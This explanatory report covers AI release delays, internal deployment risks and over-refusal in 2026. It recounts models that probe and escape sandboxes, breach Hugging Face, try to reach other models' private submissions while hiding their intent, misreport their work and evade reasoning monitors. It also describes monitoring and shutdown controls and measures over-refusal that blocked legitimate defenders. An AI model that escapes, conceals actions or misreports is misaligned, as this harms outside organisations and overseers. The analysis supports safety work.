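An early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time, and OpenAI did not know whether people would use it for purposes such as phishing. OpenAI (2024) explains in a comment to the US government that it chose a "staged release", publishing a family of models gradually so that people could study the effects of each stage. OpenAI published the full weights in November 2019, after seeing no significant misuse.

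That was fairly weak evidence of safety. A developer can't watch what people do with weights they have downloaded, and misuse of a small version may reveal little about what a larger one makes possible. OpenAI switched to an API for GPT-3 in 2020, partly so that it could change access if harmful uses appeared.

The same concern delayed OpenAI's next open-weight language model. In July 2025, the company postponed the release indefinitely, the second delay that summer. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* reports that chief executive Sam Altman wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because nobody can recall weights after release. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss less than a month later, after the malicious fine-tuning tests described earlier.

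In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It never lifted that restriction, but nine weeks later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. The ability was still dangerous, but Anthropic released Fable 5 because it had safeguards it was willing to rely on. OpenAI, by contrast, had ended the wait for GPT-2 because it saw little harm.

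### How an unreleased model can cause harm

Delaying release protects the public from customers, but a developer's own staff and systems still use the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes several dangers:

- An agent can escape from a test environment and attack other organisations.
- An employee can misuse a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, or help a foreign government obtain the weights.
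- An outsider can break into the company and gain access to an unreleased model.
- A model that helps build its successors can sabotage the research, for example by altering results or burying inconvenient ones.

The last danger, sabotage, grows as companies hand more of their work to models. By June 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Sabotage in that code could be hard to notice, since a number deliberately changed in an experiment looks much like an ordinary mistake.

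Delaying a model's release does not prevent theft of its weights, which would defeat most other mitigations. The developer has to protect every copy, including checkpoints, the versions it saves at intervals during training.

Testing can also be more dangerous than ordinary use, because testers often turn off the safeguards used in the customer version, then give the model tools and difficult hacking tasks.

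### OpenAI's long-horizon model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended internal access to an unreleased model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a mathematical problem open for decades. It had passed OpenAI's safety tests for internal use, but employees then saw behaviour that the tests had missed.

The Indian Express describes two incidents. In the first, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Researchers told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for posting on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent over an hour finding weaknesses in its sandbox, then got out and posted the results on GitHub.

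In the second incident, the model learned that other models had solved the problem it was working on, and tried to reach their private submissions. It mentioned only isolated steps of the attempt and never said openly that it was seeking unauthorised access.

Blocking GitHub would have prevented the first incident but not the second. Suspending all access also protected OpenAI against similar behaviour that it had not yet seen. During the suspension, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and retrained the model to keep track of instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines a whole session and can stop it. By the July announcement, employees had access again under continued monitoring.

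OpenAI acknowledges that tests before deployment will never fully match real use. Limited internal use can therefore serve as another stage of testing, if someone monitors the model closely enough to stop it.

### The Hugging Face incident and the first training pause

The day after that disclosure, OpenAI reported a more serious escape. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with their refusals reduced. The models used a zero-day vulnerability to leave the sandbox and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test.

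Hugging Face detected, contained and publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI only later established that its own models were responsible. Based on tests after the event, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the danger came more from running powerful models without those safeguards than from lacking a suitable mitigation.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. The company soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume.

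The developer also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Many of the tasks in this training involve running code or using tools, so an agent can escape during training as well as during a test. Suspending only employees' access would not prevent an escape during training.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the pause was narrower than the word implies. It did not cover all of OpenAI's training. But some work stopped for much longer than two weeks, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

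### Astra's delay

Astra's own test results led to further restrictions, although the model was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it paused all internal activities with the model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

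OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required a response of this kind. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a model rated High is released, and for a model rated Critical it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Delaying Astra's release would not have met the development requirement if researchers had continued to train and test it as before.

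On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. OpenAI first moved safety and alignment work (work on making models behave as people intend) to the new secure environments. This order makes sense because a complete halt would also have stopped the research and tests needed to lift the halt.

The delay ended on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got access first, with most other paying customers to follow. Users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan did not get access. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the delay, so outsiders cannot tell how much later than planned the model appeared.

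During those 27 days, OpenAI had become more certain of the danger but also more confident in its safeguards. Part of its evidence came from a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. Researchers gave models the hardest tasks from the benchmark in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

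This is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI already knew about, but it may not extend to other failures. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install.

### Internal controls for Astra

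OpenAI's main controls address both escape and theft:

- **Isolation.** Jobs that run code written by a model need stronger sandboxes. OpenAI designed the surrounding network so that breaking into one job or service does not, by itself, open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.
- **Protection of the weights.** Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* lists stronger protection for the weights and encryption among the measures OpenAI adopted in August.
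- **Fewer permissions.** OpenAI removed shared services that an attacker might exploit and reduced permanent access rights.
- **Monitoring.** Classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token it writes. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.
- **Alignment tests.** OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

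Encryption makes a stolen file of model weights useless without the key. It protects less against an intruder who reaches the computers running the model, because those computers normally have to decrypt the weights to use them. Isolation and strict permissions therefore help prevent theft of the weights as well as escape by the model.

Monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

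OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running it. That is expensive at the scale of a leading developer, but much cheaper than halting the work.

### A second escape and an 11-day pause

These controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, just over three weeks after the large training run restarted, a research model in training got around its internet restrictions. It exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and sent queries to a public chatbot.

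OpenAI's monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. If the alert had the highest priority, that delay was far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's rule allows for ruling out a false alarm. Still, OpenAI detected this escape quickly and on its own, whereas in July the victim noticed first.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, testing them and running them with tools. To prepare for a restart, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services. These flaws and errors let the agents leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

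OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers had fixed it in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI reported the flaw, so the pause also helped other Brotli users.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted by The Tribune that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production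 safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has also built a shutdown system called Control Room, which can halt a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The system acts directly on the computers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a separate off switch for each experiment. The 35 seconds start only when the order is given, so staff still have to decide quickly.

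### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. Astra was a different model from the one that had reached the internet a week earlier.

OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was insufficiently aligned, not because it had a new dangerous capability. According to a report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission more often, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

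The model had also improved by giving up less easily on difficult tasks. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. The long-horizon model had shown the same problem when it spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox.

Poor alignment is more serious in a model with strong hacking skills. An agent that exceeds its instructions may spoil a file if it can only edit documents, but it may break into another company's systems if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities. A developer may therefore reasonably hold back a model that is less trustworthy than its predecessor, even if it is no more capable.

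OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and use it for later versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.2 Astra may be the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 50 days after the news that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, although it may have been less severe. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning.

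OpenAI's release of the model depended on tighter controls as well as on the model's behaviour. After finding that the model resisted jailbreaks less well, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. It also planned that, at launch, only a small, separately approved group called Daybreak Red would get fewer cybersecurity refusals. It expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions and strengthened the isolation of training and testing.

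Thezvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the stakes rise as models improve. Some evidence supports the claim about tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so its test behaviour may be a poorer guide to how it acts in real use. If so, matching the previous model's scores would be weaker evidence of safety than those scores were in September.

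### Withdrawing a model that customers depend on

In all these 2026 cases, OpenAI or Anthropic had not yet put the model on general release. Withdrawing a model that is already in use is harder, because customers build products around its abilities. Shortly after launch, many can switch back to their previous model. A year later, they may have rewritten their software and reorganised their staff around the new one, and the old model may no longer be available.

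Developers need a way to withdraw a model even if they tested it before release. O'Brien and colleagues warn that people can make a released model more capable by giving it new tools or finding better ways to prompt it. A model that was safe enough at launch can therefore become dangerous without any change to its weights.

The most complete withdrawal O'Brien and colleagues describe is a shutdown, which can range from taking the model off the market to destroying it and its associated components. They expect developers to hesitate to shut a model down, since this can damage a company's reputation and revenue and expose it to legal claims. The company may also lose customers to a competitor that keeps a similar model on sale.

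Much of their advice is therefore about preparing for a shutdown so that it causes less disruption. Developers should decide in advance what would trigger one and who has authority to order it. Contracts should state that the developer may restrict or withdraw the model. Customers also need a fallback system, especially in areas like emergency services and energy. The fallback must also lack the dangerous ability, so the developer may have to keep an old model running for this purpose, as Anthropic does with Opus 4.8.

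Suppose an emergency service uses a model to summarise calls and suggest which vehicles to send. If the developer withdraws the model, an older one might still write adequate summaries but make worse suggestions. The service could then use the older model for summaries and have staff choose the vehicles, but only if it had tested that model with its own software and kept enough trained staff. If it had done neither, the withdrawal could endanger people immediately, and the developer would have to weigh that harm against the risk from the model.

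O'Brien and colleagues recommend that, after a shutdown, developers repair the model, restore service and review what went wrong. Restoring service too early could cause the incident to happen again, but a long interruption encourages customers to switch to other developers, whose models may have the same problem.

None of this is possible with an open-weight model, so delaying its release is the last step that the developer can fully enforce.

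### What a delay buys

A delay gives a developer time to find jailbreaks and strengthen safeguards before attackers can use the model. It may also give defenders time to repair software, but only if they can use the model or see what it finds. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview while the public could not. During most of Astra's 27-day delay, OpenAI was mainly securing its own systems and testing the model, so the delay probably improved Astra's safeguards more than the security of other companies' software.

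The main objection is that attackers will soon get the same ability elsewhere. If D is the length of the delay and L is the time until attackers have a comparable model without effective safeguards, then:

time during which the delay can keep the ability from attackers = the smaller of D and L

If attackers will have an equivalent model in 90 days, delaying release by 30 days gives up to 30 days of protection, but delaying it by 180 days gives at most 90. For the remaining 90 days, defenders and ordinary customers go without the model while attackers have an equivalent. The developer may still need the extra time to make its own agents safe.

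Estimates of L are poor. Nick Mo, who runs the security company Ridge Security Technology, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that open-weight models already had similar capabilities to Astra's. He said criminals were using "abliterated" models, which have been altered to remove their refusals. He thinks limiting legitimate customers only makes security harder.

If Mo is right, L is zero and withholding Astra gave no protection against misuse. But his remark is an opinion, and the ExploitBench results give some reason to doubt it. In May, publicly available models produced almost no complete exploits, so open-weight models would have had to improve enormously in three months to match Astra. Criminals can still do a lot of damage with weaker models, particularly against poorly protected systems.

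Leading developers can catch up with each other quickly. OpenAI was using GPT-5.6 Sol by July, about 15 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Sol later beat Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench. The two tests used different methods, so the comparison is rough. It also doesn't show when attackers could use such a model freely, since OpenAI puts safeguards on Sol.

Evidence about open-weight models is even less direct. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open-weight model called Kimi K2 in July 2025, on the same day that OpenAI postponed its own. Liberal.gr reports that Kimi K2 beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several agentic coding tests. GPT-4.1 was then about three months old, but OpenAI already had stronger models, so Kimi K2 trailed the frontier by more than that. The lag in writing exploits may also differ from the lag in ordinary coding.

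The objection that competitors could build a similar model is much weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own agents. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been just as harmful if another company could have built a similar model. Pausing to fix an insecure research environment can be worthwhile even if every competitor has an equally capable model.

It is also partly self-fulfilling, because if each company releases a dangerous model expecting the others to do so, all of them may release sooner than any would have chosen alone. thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond to the GPT-6.1 Astra decision by holding back its own next top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. On 31 August, Anthropic had called for the industry to coordinate on safety and the pace of development, according to The Straits Times. Such coordination could lengthen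 L among the companies that take part, but attackers need only one capable model from a company that stays out.

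## How much legitimate work do the restrictions cost?

Blocking requests disrupts legitimate work less visibly than withholding a model from everyone, because blocks affect a minority of users and the developer often cannot tell which of them had a good reason to ask. Much of this disruption comes from over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a legitimate request.

In 2026, over-refusal was a minor nuisance for most users of the leading models. It was much worse for biologists and security researchers, some of whom could hardly use Claude Fable 5 for their work when it launched.

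### How developers measure over-refusal

The simplest method is to give the model a set of harmless requests and count how many it refuses. A developer can also count how often its safeguards trigger in real use, or compare the model's benchmark scores with and without safeguards.

A weakness of test sets written by the developer is that the developer decides which requests are harmless. If OpenAI's monitor stops a vaccine researcher from getting help with a failed respiratory virus experiment, a test based on OpenAI's policy would count the block as correct. The score measures how well the system follows the policy, but not whether the policy is reasonable.

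The measured rate of wrongful refusals also depends on which examples are tested. OpenAI builds its general safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. These tests are useful for comparing two models, but if a model wrongly refuses 2% of the requests in them, the share of ordinary customers who are wrongly refused could be far lower.

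The term "false positive" can mean different things. Anthropic's classifiers have a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway, in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these blocks false positives. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, which seems to exclude the safety margin. Under that definition, a developer could lower its false positive rate just by declaring a wider margin.

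### Why most flags fall on innocent people

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag innocent people if malicious users are rare. Suppose 10 in a million conversations are malicious, and a classifier flags 99% of those and 0.5% of the rest. A second stage reviews the flagged conversations, blocking 95% of the malicious ones and 2% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Malicious conversations | Innocent conversations | Share that are malicious |
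|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9.9 | About 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Blocked by the second stage | 9.4 | About 100 | 8.6% |

The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of conversations that are malicious, r is the share of malicious conversations that the system flags, and f is the share of innocent conversations that it flags. When b is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on f than on r. Halving f would nearly double that share, while raising r from 99% to 100% would hardly change it. For half of the final blocks to be correct, the system could wrongly block only about one innocent conversation in 100,000.

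A single block is weak evidence against a user. It may justify passing the request to a weaker model, but not banning the account. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they seem, because a virologist doing ordinary work might trigger the same classifier every day.

The 100 wrongful blocks are 0.01% of all traffic, but they would not be spread evenly, so the overall rate can obscure serious disruption to one profession's work. If all 100 fell on 2,000 conversations started by virologists and security researchers, those users would lose 5% of their conversations.

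### Safety and over-refusal in biology

Results for GPT-6 Astra show what OpenAI gained and lost by making its biology safeguards stricter. SecureBio's BioTIER test covered the model together with its safeguards, while OpenAI's own test covered only the model's trained refusals, without the monitor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: refused requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
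| SecureBio: allowed benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |
| OpenAI: safe answers to severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: safe answers to dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: benign requests not over-refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |

In SecureBio's test, the share of benign requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's test found a smaller rise, from 1.1% to 2.2%, which the company calls a slight regression. Some of the difference may be because only SecureBio's test included the monitor. SecureBio's questions may also be harder to classify. Besides outright blocks, BioTIER counts "soft" refusals (answers with no real substance), which a count of blocks alone would miss.

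Whether the change from Sol to Astra was worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. If one biology request in 1,000 is harmful and SecureBio's rates hold for real traffic, Astra would stop 0.17 more harmful requests per 1,000 than Sol and refuse 37 more benign ones. That is about 220 extra wrongful refusals for each extra harmful request stopped. This could still be worthwhile if the harmful request might contribute to a pandemic and the benign ones are homework questions, but less so if the benign ones come from people developing vaccines.

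Developers can sometimes make a model safer without increasing over-refusal. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5, which came before Sol, handled 91.7% of benign requests without over-refusing and answered 95.8% of severe ones safely. Astra did better on both. OpenAI also reports that, across its wider safety tests, Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. Biology is an exception when Astra is compared with Sol.

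### How often Fable 5's safeguards triggered

Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards deliberately broad so that it could release the model sooner. At the release in June 2026, the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) stated that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The trigger rate differs from the over-refusal rate because some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, though most probably were not. If the trigger rate was close to 5%, almost 50,000 of every million sessions would have included a fallback, and very few of those users can have been planning an attack.

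Outside testers met the safeguards more often, because their tests contain more science and difficult technical work than everyday use does. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results:

- Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Most were science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.
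- Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

Vals AI's scores show that an average can hide how much legitimate work the safeguards block. On the company's overall index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. A business that rarely asks about science would hardly notice the safeguards, but a science department could not use the model for many questions without Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

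The effects of Anthropic's restriction on frontier AI development are even more concentrated. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026), but a team that builds AI models could run into it all the time.

Security specialists complained about Fable 5 soon after its launch. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that the model rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. These individual reports don't show how often the safeguards block legitimate work, but they are consistent with Vals AI's finding.

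Refusal counts don't measure all of the burden on legitimate users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a block with text they did not write. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those flagged by the biology classifier. The charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but they also apply to innocent users.

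The safeguards also made it harder to evaluate Fable 5 independently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, which testers had to search to learn which model had answered. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic would have kept the test's secret questions for 30 days.

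All these tests count blocked tasks, so a block that someone avoids by rewording a sentence counts the same as one that ends a week's work. Because the tests don't follow researchers at work, they don't measure how many hours a researcher loses to a block or how many projects people abandon.

### Hugging Face's refused requests

Over-refusal can matter most in an emergency. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events from the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's escaped models. While responding to the attack, the security team planned to have AI agents reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys.

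The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. Analysing the log required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work". At the time, Fable 5 was running a stricter cyber classifier that Anthropic had introduced on 1 July.

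Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face finished an analysis in hours that it said would normally take days.

The blocks in this case probably did little for safety. The defenders wanted to understand an attack that had already happened, but the classifiers treated this work the same as writing new exploits. An attacker with similar hardware could also have downloaded GLM-5.2. The safeguards could still be useful in general, because a model that can interpret an attack log may be much worse than Fable 5 at writing new exploits.

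Strict blocking clearly pushed defenders towards a less guarded model in this case, but Hugging Face is an unusual company. Its business is hosting open-weight models, and it had the hardware and staff to run one at short notice. A hospital under attack might have gone without a model. Hugging Face also had another good reason to use its own computers, since the log contained credentials that it did not want to send to an outside company.

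There is some evidence of a wider shift. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. They may move to another guarded model, such as one of OpenAI's, rather than to an open-weight one. If many defenders chose open-weight models, developers of guarded models would lose customers and see less of how people respond to real attacks.

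Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before an incident happens. It did not conclude that developers should drop their safeguards. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives defenders similar advice. It calls the difficulty the "guardrail-asymmetry problem" because the defender's tools have restrictions and the attacker's may not.

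Trusted access could also help, but a company has to join before it is attacked, because it cannot realistically wait for vetting while an intruder is in its network. Most companies do not think of themselves as security organisations, so they may never apply.

### Changing the restrictions after launch

Anthropic changed its safeguards several times in the three months after it launched Fable 5, and not always in the same direction.

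| Change in 2026 | Effect on ordinary users | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July: new cyber classifier for Fable 5 | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging | Amazon researchers had bypassed the old safeguards |
| July: Opus 5 released with narrower cyber blocks | About 85% fewer interventions expected than on Fable 5 | Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5 at writing exploits |
| August: narrower biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | The original classifier blocked many harmless questions |
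| September: Fable 5.1 allowed to look for flaws in source code | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | This work helps defenders more than attackers |

#### The July tightening

The first change followed a much more drastic restriction. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

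The evidence of danger was weak. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but if its tests are right, the restrictions blocked help that attackers could get from other models. Fable 5's users lost the model for 19 days and then got more false alarms. The classifier may still have been worth adding if it persuaded the government to lift the controls.

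#### Narrower blocks on Opus 5

Anthropic had better evidence for relaxing the blocks on Opus 5, because its tests had shown that the model was relatively weak at exploiting flaws. Anthropic therefore let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the code programmers write. It still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing, and searches for flaws in binaries, the compiled files that computers run.

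Anthropic based the expected 85% reduction on its own testing before release, and a benchmark result is similar. According to thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, the safety classifiers triggered on 42% of FrontierBench before the change and on 5% with Opus 5, a fall of 88%. The classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on that benchmark. These results suggest that much of the earlier blocking was unnecessary, although a system that never triggers on a benchmark might also miss some real attacks.

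#### Biology on Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figures.

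The large reduction shows that the original block was broad. If the new classifier removed about 85% of biology fallbacks, then roughly that share of the earlier ones were for requests that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer. Many of these requests were everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork.

Professional biologists gained much less, because Fable 5 still redirected questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

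#### Finding flaws with Fable 5.1

On 1 September, Anthropic also allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. It reasoned that people who have a program's source code are more often defenders, while attackers often have only the binary. It could not reuse its argument for Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 was even better at writing exploits than Mythos 5.

That reasoning works well for software whose owner keeps the code private, but less well for open-source software, because attackers can read that code too. Still, blocking Fable 5.1 from looking for flaws in source code would have inconvenienced defenders without keeping much from attackers, since anyone could already use Opus 5 to do it. On Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Opus 5.

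Anthropic also tested whether the looser safeguards still caught harmful work, and Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in the test set. In a sample of real traffic about finding vulnerabilities, they blocked less defensive work than Fable 5's classifiers had. Anthropic ran these tests itself and used a language model to grade the traffic.

Some of the 60% reduction in interventions came from permitting a kind of work that Anthropic had previously chosen to block, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifiers became. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges this but gives no separate figure for the improvement in accuracy.

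Fable 5.1's safeguards still lower its performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, it scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and fewer restrictions, scored 60.9%. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the safeguards removed more than half of the lead that Fable 5.1 would otherwise have had over it. Anthropic planned to give more biologists and security professionals access to Mythos 5.1 through its verification programmes, but at launch only a set of US organisations could use it.

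## How should a developer choose, and who checks the choice?

The best restriction depends mainly on the harm a developer is trying to prevent. Six questions help to narrow the choice:

- How would the harm come about? Blocks and vetting work on customers who ask for help. An agent that might cause harm by itself needs limits on its tools and network access. Only good security and capability removal help against someone who steals the weights.
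- Does an attacker need one success or many? Usage caps and account bans can interrupt a project that takes hundreds of answers, but not one that takes a single answer.
- Can anyone undo the harm? If not, the developer cannot afford to learn from the first failure, and has more reason to accept false alarms.
- Who needs the ability for good ends? Vetting is practical for a few thousand specialists, but not for everyone who writes advertisements.
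- Will the weights stay private? If not, the developer can enforce almost nothing after release.
- How fast can the developer apply the restriction, and how fast can it lift it?

Speed matters most when a finding comes as a surprise. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer within hours of a government order in June 2026, but took until August to replace the model's broad biology block with a narrower one. Filtering the training data would have required pretraining a new model. A developer can therefore start with a crude restriction, as long as it refines that restriction later.

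How good a safeguard has to be depends on how many attempts must succeed to cause serious harm and how likely it is that the harm can be undone. Suppose 20 groups a year make a serious attempt at some harm, and each has a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. A safeguard that cuts each group's chance to 0.5% lowers that chance to about 10%. That would be an excellent result against online fraud, but a 10% annual chance of a pandemic would be intolerable.

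### Exploits, pathogens and persuasion

| Question | Writing exploits | Help with pathogens | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would the harm come about? | A customer attacks someone, or an agent does so by itself | A customer follows the advice in a laboratory | A customer sends messages or runs chatbots on a large scale |
| One success or many? | One exploit can work on many targets | Many answers, but only one finished weapon | Usually thousands of messages |
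| Can anyone undo it? | Often in part, with patches and backups | No, once a disease spreads | Slowly, and not after an election |
| Who needs the ability? | Anyone who maintains software | A fairly small number of researchers | Charities, health agencies, advertisers, campaigners |
| Best main restriction | Trusted access, with isolation for agents | Strict blocking, with removal where possible | Limits on volume and use |

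#### Exploit development

Many defenders need a model that can write exploits, and removing this ability would probably damage the model's ordinary programming skills. The most promising combination is to block exploit writing for the public, allow it for vetted defenders, and run agents in isolated, monitored environments.

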